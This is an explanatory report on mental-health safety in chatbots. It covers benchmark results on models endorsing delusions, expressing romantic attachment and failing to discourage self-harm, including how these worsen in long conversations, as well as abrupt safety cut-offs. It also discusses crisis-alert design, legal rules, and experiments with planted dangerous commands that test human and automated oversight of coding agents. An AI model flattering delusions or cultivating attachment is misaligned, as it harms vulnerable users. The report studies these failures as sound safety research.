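Researchers cannot ethically put vulnerable people into delusional conversations to compare models. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, instead turned the same chat logs into a test. It works in four steps:

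1. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and kept those in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviours. This left 589 different histories from 18 users, with 12,591 messages.
2. At each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply.
3. The researchers score this reply and discard it. The next test continues from the original transcript, so the model cannot steer the conversation somewhere better or worse.
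4. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges from 0 to 10 how strongly the reply shows the behaviour. A cut-off for each behaviour turns the score into a yes or no.

The paper reports 77.9% accuracy for the automated judge, measured against human ratings. That figure comes from the earlier chat-log study, which used a Gemini model. GPT-5.1 reached 79.8% on the messages that both had judged. Because about one verdict in five is wrong, small differences between models deserve little weight.

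The table shows three of the 16 behaviours, as percentages of replies. For the first two, lower is better.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
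| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

The logs score worst partly because the researchers selected the worst stretches of them. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, it did much better than the original chatbots, most of which were also GPT-4o. The original product also had instructions and memory that the test leaves out, so the researchers think the test may understate how often some real chatbots behave this way.

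OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies, a category that combines four behaviours, in 15.6% of cases, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. Most of GPT-5.4's delusional replies were mystical talk about awakening and consciousness, which appeared in 41.1% of the replies tested for it.

But newer or larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o gave delusional replies more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 32.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 64.1%, against 56.0% for the smaller Flash-Lite version, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its "mini" version. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no statistically reliable difference. In one case, a Qwen model's written reasoning included a reminder not to claim real sentience, but went on to frame the user's belief as role-play, and the reply addressed her as "my love".

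A single score is not enough to judge a model's safety. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of replies. A company that measured only harmful statements would have rated it among the safest models.

The most important result for long conversations comes from a separate test of GPT-5.4, in which the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation before each history. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the added messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. Each additional 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic or friendly attachment by about 6. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, so imitation of its earlier replies does not fully explain them.

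The self-harm figures come from 40 histories from six users. The two rates also partly describe different conversations, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. The test counts every reply in a history, including some that may not have needed to repeat the advice. Even so, a company that tests only short conversations will probably overestimate how safe its model is for the people who use it most.

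### Trained responses

Developers can train a model to flatter less, claim no feelings, question implausible beliefs and respond well to a crisis. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that training can change these behaviours a great deal, but they do not show which part of the training made the difference or whether users fared better.

Training a model to avoid sycophancy may remove some of the warmth that benefits users. One message in DelusionEval came from a person celebrating 30 days without alcohol or drugs. The judge counted a model's hearty congratulations as positive affirmation, one of the behaviours in the sycophancy category. A developer who trained a model to avoid every behaviour in that category would make it respond worse to messages like this one.

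A chatbot can disagree with users and still support them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which distress fell more after a week among participants who had one session with a chatbot that challenged their beliefs than among those who only filled in questionnaires. Some participants valued the chatbot's directness, but others found it uncomfortable.

Models can also refuse too abruptly. Ni and Yang describe a user who felt deeply understood until a safety message cut the conversation off. They propose a gradual ending in which the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, explains its limits in plain words, offers two to four safe options and plans the next step with her. Their article is a viewpoint that does not test the method. The final stage also invites the user to return, which might comfort someone in a crisis but could deepen the dependence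 of someone who already returns every night.

### Break suggestions and session limits

A break suggestion appears after a certain time and lets the user decide whether to stop. Experiments with phone apps give some reason to expect this to have an effect. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a study of 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with an option to cancel, reduced openings by 57% over six weeks. However, that pause came before people started using the app, while a chat reminder interrupts a conversation already under way. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of reminders on short-video platforms, raises the concern that such messages lose their effect as users get used to them.

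Most people find a break reminder briefly annoying, but someone who has just described the worst day of her life may feel dismissed by it. The software should therefore wait for a change of subject before showing the reminder, rather than relying on elapsed time alone.

A session limit ends the conversation, which directly addresses constant availability and lost sleep. It also clears the accumulated messages, which the DelusionEval results suggest could make later replies safer, unless memory carries the same beliefs into the next chat. But its drawbacks are also greater. A user may have no one else to talk to at 3 a.m., or may move to a chatbot with no safeguards.

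In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six mild obstacles built into a chatbot, such as a minimum message length, with 24 people doing writing tasks. They had rejected long lockouts, which seemed out of proportion and might feel punitive. All six obstacles added work and time, and made people feel that the text was more their own. The study did not involve distressed users, but it suggests that even small obstacles are a noticeable burden. A sensible design would let users choose their own limit, warn them shortly before the end, and keep crisis information available afterwards.

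### Switching to another model

With routing, software monitors the conversation and switches to a more cautious model when it detects a risk. This requires a reliable detector and a better model.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a detector for one-sided emotional attachment. The researchers had Claude write 30 dialogues: ten with such attachment, ten with only flattery and ten with neither. Claude then judged each dialogue five times after every message. The results depended on how many of the five judgments had to find attachment for a conversation to be blocked.

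| Votes needed | Attached dialogues blocked | Flattering dialogues wrongly blocked | Ordinary dialogues wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect result in the first row comes from short dialogues invented by the same model that judged them, and real cases are less clear. The detector also processed about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot, which would make it expensive.

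Even a good detector will mostly flag the wrong people when the condition is rare. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 630 users with signs and 9,993 without. Only about 6% of the flagged users would show signs, so the response to a flag has to be acceptable to the other 94%.

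The second requirement is easier to assess because DelusionEval resembles a handover, in that a new model receives a conversation that another chatbot has shaped. GPT-5.4 responded far better than GPT-4o from the same starting points, which supports routing to a model that has done well in such a test. There is less evidence for only increasing the amount of reasoning. Since longer histories made GPT-5.4 less safe, the software might pass on only the latest messages and a short note of any mention of suicide. None of these studies tested this, and a note that left out something important would create a new danger.

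Users may notice the switch. Someone who confides in an assistant and suddenly gets a different tone may think she has done something wrong. Explaining the change to her in a sentence would be more honest than making it silently, although she would also learn that the software had assessed her.

### Limits on memory and persona

An assistant's memory can carry a false belief from one conversation into the next. If it has stored "the landlord is trying to force her out" about a tenant, the assistant will treat the landlord's next letter as further proof. Storing "she suspects that the landlord wants her out" keeps the context without presenting her suspicion as fact. A company can go further and keep emotional conversations out of memory altogether.

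Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats. This access made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model, so people might not miss memory much in ordinary use. But without it, someone with a long illness would have to explain the illness again in each chat, and the assistant would have no record that a user had mentioned suicide the week before. DelusionEval did not include memory, so it cannot measure how much memory contributes to delusions.

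A persona limit prevents the model from claiming feelings, romance or a unique bond. Moore and colleagues recommend this for all general-purpose chatbots, based on the chat logs. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is stronger evidence because it shows that a warmer persona causes attachment without making the model more helpful.

People who enjoy fiction and role-play, and know that it is fiction, lose the most from these limits. An exception for stories would spare them, but it could also leave some users unprotected. One participant in the chat-log study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Another pasted a ritual message into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality, which shows how easily a determined user can get around a limit.

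Suddenly taking a persona away is also risky. Several users feared that "their" chatbot would be erased, and one wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. Companies that change or withdraw a persona should announce it early and avoid language that suggests a death, but it is better not to build the attachment at all.

### The objection of paternalism

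Adults may spend their evenings as they like, and many choose activities that leave them lonelier or short of sleep. A person who finds comfort in a chatbot can reasonably ask why a company should limit their use because of what happened to 19 people who volunteered their logs. The trials found no dramatic harm in ordinary users. Limits would also most hurt people with the fewest alternatives, such as those who cannot afford a therapist.

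An automated system that judges users' beliefs in real time will sometimes treat an unusual faith or a justified suspicion as an illness, for example when a tenant rightly suspects that her landlord wants her out. Religious themes appeared in 18 of the 102 reports with delusions, but many healthy people also hold religious beliefs that others find implausible. Morrin and colleagues' clinically experienced raters agreed only moderately on whether a report described a delusion at all.

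The usual reply is that some of these safeguards protect the user's ability to choose. If a model stops claiming to love a user, she loses no information she could have used, and she can still talk to it all night. There is also no neutral setting to return to, because the company has already decided how warm and agreeable the model will be. Under Beauchamp and Faden's test of voluntariness, a user who stays because an app made her feel guilty about leaving has not chosen freely.

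This reply is a convincing argument for honesty about what the model is and for an end to manipulative goodbyes, but a weaker one for safeguards that override what the user wants. Unless someone seems to be in immediate danger, locking users out or secretly switching models needs stronger evidence than 19 logs and 185 reports. The reply also offers little reason to interfere with a person who understands what the chatbot is, has weighed the alternatives and still prefers it to human company.

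In many of the remaining cases, the user can decide in advance. In January the tenant could tell the assistant to stop at midnight, to question her if she talks about the landlord every day for a week, or to involve a person she has named, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature allows. When she wants the limit gone in June, the question is whether her earlier or current wishes should count, as with a spending limit set on a calmer day. If changes to the settings take effect only the next day, she cannot remove the limit on impulse at two in the morning, but she can remove it if she still wants to the following afternoon.

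## Bringing in another person when a user may be in danger

A model can answer someone in danger kindly, question a false belief or suggest a break, but only another person can sit with her or take her to a doctor. Somebody has to decide who that person will be, what justifies contacting them and how much they may be told. The tenant can make these choices herself in January by naming her sister. If she doesn't, the company, which knows much less about her life, will have to make them in June.

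### Trusted Contact, step by step

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to choose someone in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the setup guide, OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, describe the process:

1. The user opens the settings, enters the name and email address of one adult, and ticks a consent box.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. Until then the feature is inactive.
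3. Automated systems look for signs that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern.
4. If they find such signs, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact. It also encourages her to get in touch herself and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, without any chat details or transcript.
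7. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also leave the role.

This design keeps a human in the loop because a reviewer decides whether to send each alert. But an unreviewed flag is more dangerous than an email left waiting for approval, because the tenant's sister won't be alerted if nobody reviews it. Step 4 partly covers this gap because it reaches the user before a reviewer sees the flag.

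The user consents in step 1 and the contact consents in step 2. Step 4 informs the user but does not ask for her consent again, and there is a good reason to get it earlier. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR (2026) that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes this would probably say no if ChatGPT asked at that moment whether it could write to her sister. In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside, who heads a suicide prevention non-profit, people who had lived through suicidal thoughts or attempts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

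Advance consent only counts if the user knows what she is permitting. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample alert, so a user can read roughly what her contact would receive. It also states that a conversation goes to human review only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify her contact. The page is less clear about what triggers an alert. It mentions only suicide, while the May announcement covers self-harm more broadly, so a user who injures herself without wanting to die can't be sure that her contact would be alerted.

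The contact has to agree to the role because it is demanding. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking the user plainly whether they are thinking about suicide, staying calm if they say yes, and calling the emergency services if they are in immediate danger. It stresses that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. The contact may feel responsible anyway, so OpenAI also recommends that the two talk beforehand about what kind of check-in would help.

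Each account can have only one contact, who may be asleep or on a plane when the alert arrives, and OpenAI warns users not to treat the feature as an emergency service. When a user removes a contact, the contact receives a notice. This is courteous to a friend, but it could put a woman at risk if her controlling partner had insisted on being the contact and she wanted to remove him quietly.

The larger problem may be that few people know the feature exists. When NPR looked for it in September 2026, a new user completed sign-up without seeing it mentioned. Asked directly, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice mode. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who seems distressed, but a person who first learns of it then has lost the advantage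 of deciding on a calmer day.

### What reviewers add, and where they become the limit

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is still the best guide to how many might need such help. The same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some users belong to both groups. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimate of suicidal planning or intent is also not a count of users at serious risk, since some people write such things without being in immediate danger and others are in danger without writing anything.

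In a hypothetical example that uses the 0.15% figure, 1,500 of 1,000,000 weekly users are at serious risk. A detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones.

| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total | Share at serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 | 0.15% |
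| Flags from the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 | 12% |
| Alerts after human review | 1,215 | 499 | 1,714 | 71% |

Only about 12% of the flags are right because, as with psychosis and mania, the condition is rare. If software sent the alerts without human review, nearly 10,000 people would get a frightening message about a friend who was not in serious danger. The reviewers prevent about 9,500 of these messages, but they also dismiss the flags for 135 people whom the detector had correctly identified. They can't help the 150 people the detector missed, because they never see those conversations.

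At ten minutes each, reviewing 11,335 flags takes about 1,900 hours. Spread evenly over a week, this keeps just over 11 people busy day and night. A team with 12 people always on duty could handle 72 flags an hour, slightly more than the average of 67 that arrive. If flags arrive 50% faster in the evening, the queue grows by about 29 an hour, and within two and a half hours a new flag waits an hour before anyone opens it. The average review time could therefore be under an hour even if there are long delays when the most people need help. OpenAI's announcement gives the target but no figures on how often the team meets it.

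The example can't describe ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). With that many users, the same rates would require about 47,000 full-time reviewers, but OpenAI has a "small team". Either few users have enrolled, or the detector flags a much smaller share of them than in the example, or, probably, both.

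A stricter detector gives reviewers less work but misses more people. Suppose it wrongly flags only 0.1% of users who are not at risk, but finds only 60% of those who are. It then produces about 1,900 flags, nearly half of them correct, and reviewing them takes about 320 hours instead of 1,900. But it misses 600 people at serious risk, compared with 150 for the first detector. A company that reports only the share of its flags that were correct would appear to have improved.

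Trained people also disagree. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. They rated the replies, not the danger to the user, which may be harder to judge from text alone.

Some mental health chatbots do not promise that a person will step in. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Alison Darcy explains that Woebot, the chatbot her company built, repeatedly told users that it was not a crisis service and that no human would read their messages in real time. When it detected worrying language, it repeated this and directed them to services staffed by people. This avoids the danger of someone waiting for help that isn't coming. Darcy's team also labelled data in each research setting to measure how many of the detector's flags were right and how many cases it missed. She reports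 no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users, though the company could only count the events it learned of. She also admits that such thorough safety work was so slow and expensive that others might be tempted to skip it.

### Alerts that the user did not ask for

Parents and the police can learn of a danger even if the user never chose to involve them. The comparison below uses OpenAI's three routes for bringing in another person.

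| | Trusted Contact | Parental alert | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The adult user, with the contact's agreement | The parent, through a linked account | The company |
| Main concern | Suicide | Danger to a teenager, including self-harm and eating disorders | Violence against others |
| Who responds | A friend or relative | A parent | Officers who usually don't know the user |
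| Cost of a false alarm | An awkward call | Conflict at home and lost privacy | A police visit or an investigation |

Parents have a stronger claim to be told than friends do, since they are responsible for the child and a 14-year-old may not be able to judge the danger. But an alert can do harm if the parent is causing the distress. A designer could let a teenager add a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and let reviewers write to that person when the conversation mentions abuse at home.

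It is unclear how reliably OpenAI's parental alerts work. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent account, and no parent account received an alert. Parent accounts received alerts only when the linked account already had weeks of sensitive conversations. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to professional help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

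OpenAI disputes the findings. It told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have taken place before the accounts' parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). The institute says it had confirmed that its accounts were in the new teen mode, but that doesn't quite settle whether the alerts were switched on.

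Both explanations fit the pattern, because older accounts would receive alerts whether the detector relies on accumulated history, as the institute suspects, or activation takes time. A tester could distinguish between them by linking new accounts, using them only for homework for several weeks, and then mentioning suicide. If no alert came, slow activation would no longer be a plausible explanation. Either way, a parent who links an account today and relies on alerts tonight has less protection than she thinks. The institute receives money from the industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, but says OpenAI had no say over the findings.

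### The Tumbler Ridge case

Contacting the police is the most intrusive of the three routes, and one company's decision not to do so is now being disputed in court. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user who had described gun violence. The company reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

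O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that, from what the company could see at the time, it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral. According to Fortune (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some urged the company's leaders to do so, according to The Standard, but the leaders decided against it.

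British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the complaint alleges reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the leadership applied a higher threshold and declined. Victims and their families have brought 37 other lawsuits. In Tiền Phong's *Nạn nhân vụ xả súng ở Canada đệ đơn kiện OpenAI*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of global affairs took part in the decision or that politics and public relations influenced it. His denial does not address what the reviewers recommended. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that all the claims are untested and that no court has ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company.

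If the complaint is right, the detector and the reviewers both worked, and the failure came at a third stage, where someone with more authority could overrule them. A company that adds human review therefore has to settle whether reviewers decide or only advise. If they only advise, the company should record each overruled recommendation and the reason, so that someone who wasn't involved in the decisions can later look for patterns.

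Closing the account also did not end the danger. The user had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting, when the police released the user's name. A ban keeps a company from giving the user further help, but the company may also lose sight of what happens next.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that a referral no longer depends on the user having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today, and Altman apologised to the town in April. The right decision is easier to see after a shooting, though, because nobody hears about the users who wrote similar things and hurt no one. Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI argued for a high threshold because an unexpected police visit to someone's home can itself be distressing.

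Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge whether the new threshold is better. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company gave no baseline for that figure, which is roughly one referral for every five million weekly users. Readers cannot tell whether this is too many or too few without knowing how many accounts the reviewers considered or what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

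### What the companion-chatbot laws require

Laws on companion chatbots now set minimum rules for such situations. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, California's SB 243 in January 2026, and China's rules on human-like AI services in July 2026. The column on China describes the public draft of December 2025, which may differ from the adopted wording.

| | California | New York | China (draft) |
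|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is an AI | When a reasonable person could take it for a human, and always to users known to be minors | At the start, though once a day is enough, and every three hours of continued use | Prominently, with pop-ups at first use, at each new login and at signs of over-reliance |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours for users known to be minors | No duty | A reminder after two hours of continuous use |
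| Crisis procedure | A published protocol that includes referral to a crisis service | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service | An emergency procedure that includes contacting a guardian or emergency contact |
| Human takeover | No duty | No duty | When a user explicitly states an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm |

These rules cover general assistants only if they act as companions. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts tools used only for purposes such as customer service. New York's depends on whether the system remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Either definition might cover an assistant that a tenant confides in every night, though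 neither would cover one that only answers a landlord's emails.

Neither American law requires a company to bring in another person. A chatbot complies by showing the number of a crisis line, and a human becomes involved only if the user calls. Trusted Contact goes further, and the Chinese draft goes further still. California will move in the same direction for minors under Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027. It includes requirements on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill, which is named after a 16-year-old whose parents sued the company after his suicide.

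A human takeover lets the user talk to a person, but it needs many more staff than a review. If each of the 11,335 flags in the illustrative example led to a 30-minute conversation, the work would grow from 1,900 hours to about 5,700. Limiting takeovers to explicit statements, as the draft does, keeps the number manageable but leaves out people who only hint at what they intend. The person who takes over also has to say so, or the user will believe she is still confiding in a machine.

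The laws also differ in enforcement. In California, a person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while in New York only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. These counts won't show whether users called the numbers they were given.

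### False alarms, surveillance and silence

How serious a false alarm is depends mostly on who responds. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, B the good that a correct alert does and H the harm of a needless one. Sending the alert is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

or, put differently, when p is greater than H/(B + H). Suppose that B is 20 times the harm of a needless call from a friend. An alert to the friend is then worth sending if it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. If a needless police visit does ten times as much harm as the call, and a justified one does the same good, the threshold rises to 33%. The unreviewed flags in the example, at 12%, would justify writing to a sister but not sending officers. This is a reason to match the threshold to the response and to try the gentler one first where there is time. The weak point of the calculation is B, because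 nobody has measured how much good an alert does.

The objection about surveillance can be answered convincingly for Trusted Contact, but less so for police referrals. Users sign up for Trusted Contact, and ChatGPT warns them before staff read a conversation for this purpose. Violent users do not sign up for anything, so a company has to monitor everyone to find them. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a lower legal threshold for reporting would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that critics of such duties also ask how far the state should compel private companies to work on its behalf.

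Supporters of reporting can reply that OpenAI was already watching in this case, and that its restraint protected only the privacy of a user who went on to kill. Geist accepts that a referral would have been better in hindsight. He would prefer that companies publish their standards and yearly totals, and that governments set uniform rules if those standards prove too strict. This order seems better, because legislators need to know what a threshold is before they can sensibly lower it.

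People may also stop confiding in a chatbot once they know it can alert someone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. An automatic alert might have brought one of them to her in time, but if she had known about it, she might not have told ChatGPT either. Voluntary enrolment reduces this risk because people who want to keep their conversations private can leave the feature off. But Lockman expects that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts will also be more reluctant to sign up. If so, the feature is most likely to protect people who already find it easier to ask for help.

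No published data show whether alerts to contacts, parents or the police reduce self-harm or violence. Lockman considers human connection a well-established protective factor but wants to see research on the feature's impact before she believes that it saves lives. Comparing users who enrol with those who don't would be misleading because the two groups differ from the start. OpenAI could instead show the offer prominently to a randomly chosen half of its adult users and compare the two halves. Even a large trial might miss an effect on deaths because suicide is rare, but it could show whether more people in distress heard from someone they knew within a day.

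## Testing whether the human check works

A company can test an approval prompt by showing a harmful request to the person who is supposed to stop it and recording what they do. Crisis alerts are harder to test because nobody can create a crisis to find out whether an alert saves someone. Medical researchers were testing whether people catch a computer's mistakes before AI agents were common. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

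### A test with planted errors

For the tenant's assistant, a test with volunteers and simulated accounts could work like this:

1. The testers write a set of requests that a user should refuse, such as a rent payment to an account that isn't the landlord's. People outside the design team confirm that each one is wrong.
2. They add harmless requests that look unusual, such as a first payment to a real plumber.
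3. They randomly assign each volunteer to a version with no check, a human check, an automated reviewer (a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions), or both checks.
4. They place the harmful requests at random points, some early in the session and some late, and keep them rare.
5. The software records each answer to a planted request but never carries the request out. The testers explain the test to the volunteers afterwards.
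6. For each version and each part of the session, they report the catch rate and the false-block rate, which is the share of harmless actions that a reviewer stops.

The test needs both the catch rate and the false-block rate because a person who refuses every request also catches every harmful one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer with a 5% false-block rate refuses about 50 harmless requests per 1,000 and stops at most one harmful one. The version with no check provides a baseline for measuring how much time the other versions add and which harmful actions would have failed anyway, for example because a sandbox contained them.

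The planted requests determine what the test measures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain anything. A user who approves it may have been paying full attention, so testers should score these requests separately and treat a mistaken approval as a fault in the prompt.

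Missing information is also hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the systems may also have raised many unfounded objections. Human reviewers may do better or worse, but a test of consent prompts should include some that leave out an important fact, such as the presence of an attachment.

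Small tests give imprecise estimates. If 7 of 50 volunteers catch a planted harmful request, the catch rate is 14%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 26%. If a prompt is worth keeping only when people catch at least 10% of harmful requests, this test is too small to show whether to keep it. To reliably detect a drop in attention that lowers the catch rate from 17% to 5%, testers need about 100 people who see the harmful request early and another 100 who see it late.

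### Why approval rate and decision time mislead

Most companies already record how often and how quickly users approve, which costs much less than running a test. But a high approval rate, such as Claude Code's 97%, doesn't separate careful users from careless ones. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a run of approvals may reflect a deadline rather than trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users would look careless from their approval rate alone, because they turned on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

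Reviewers who often reject a system's recommendations may still be judging badly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence on American judges who see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Judges regularly overrode recommendations to release people, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

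Decision time is somewhat more informative. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and repaired 28 of the 71 such defects with a recorded outcome. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

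Part of that difference is probably repair time, since only people who had found the defect repaired it. A long delay can also mean the user has left the room, and a quick answer can come from someone who recognises a routine command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at changes in combination, for example whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer as requests become more complex. A company can use these patterns to decide when to run a test with planted errors, but they can't replace the test.

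Counting how often users open the details or run a check has a similar weakness. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but in 23 of these the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example did not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

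Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much either. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported a much larger test with planted errors in August 2026, when it made an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

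The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other entries in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
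| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943. That is a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

The person adds so little partly because people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of 6. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, a single command that both often missed could explain much of the overlap.

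People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. In the earlier invented example of payments, where a prompt costs $1 and breaks even at a catch rate of 10%, the prompt would save $1.70 early in the session but only 50 cents later, which is less than it costs.

Tiredness may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they are more likely to be in the group that had already answered 50. Placing the command at random would not fully solve this if testers worked at different speeds. A stricter test would set the number of earlier prompts for each tester in advance.

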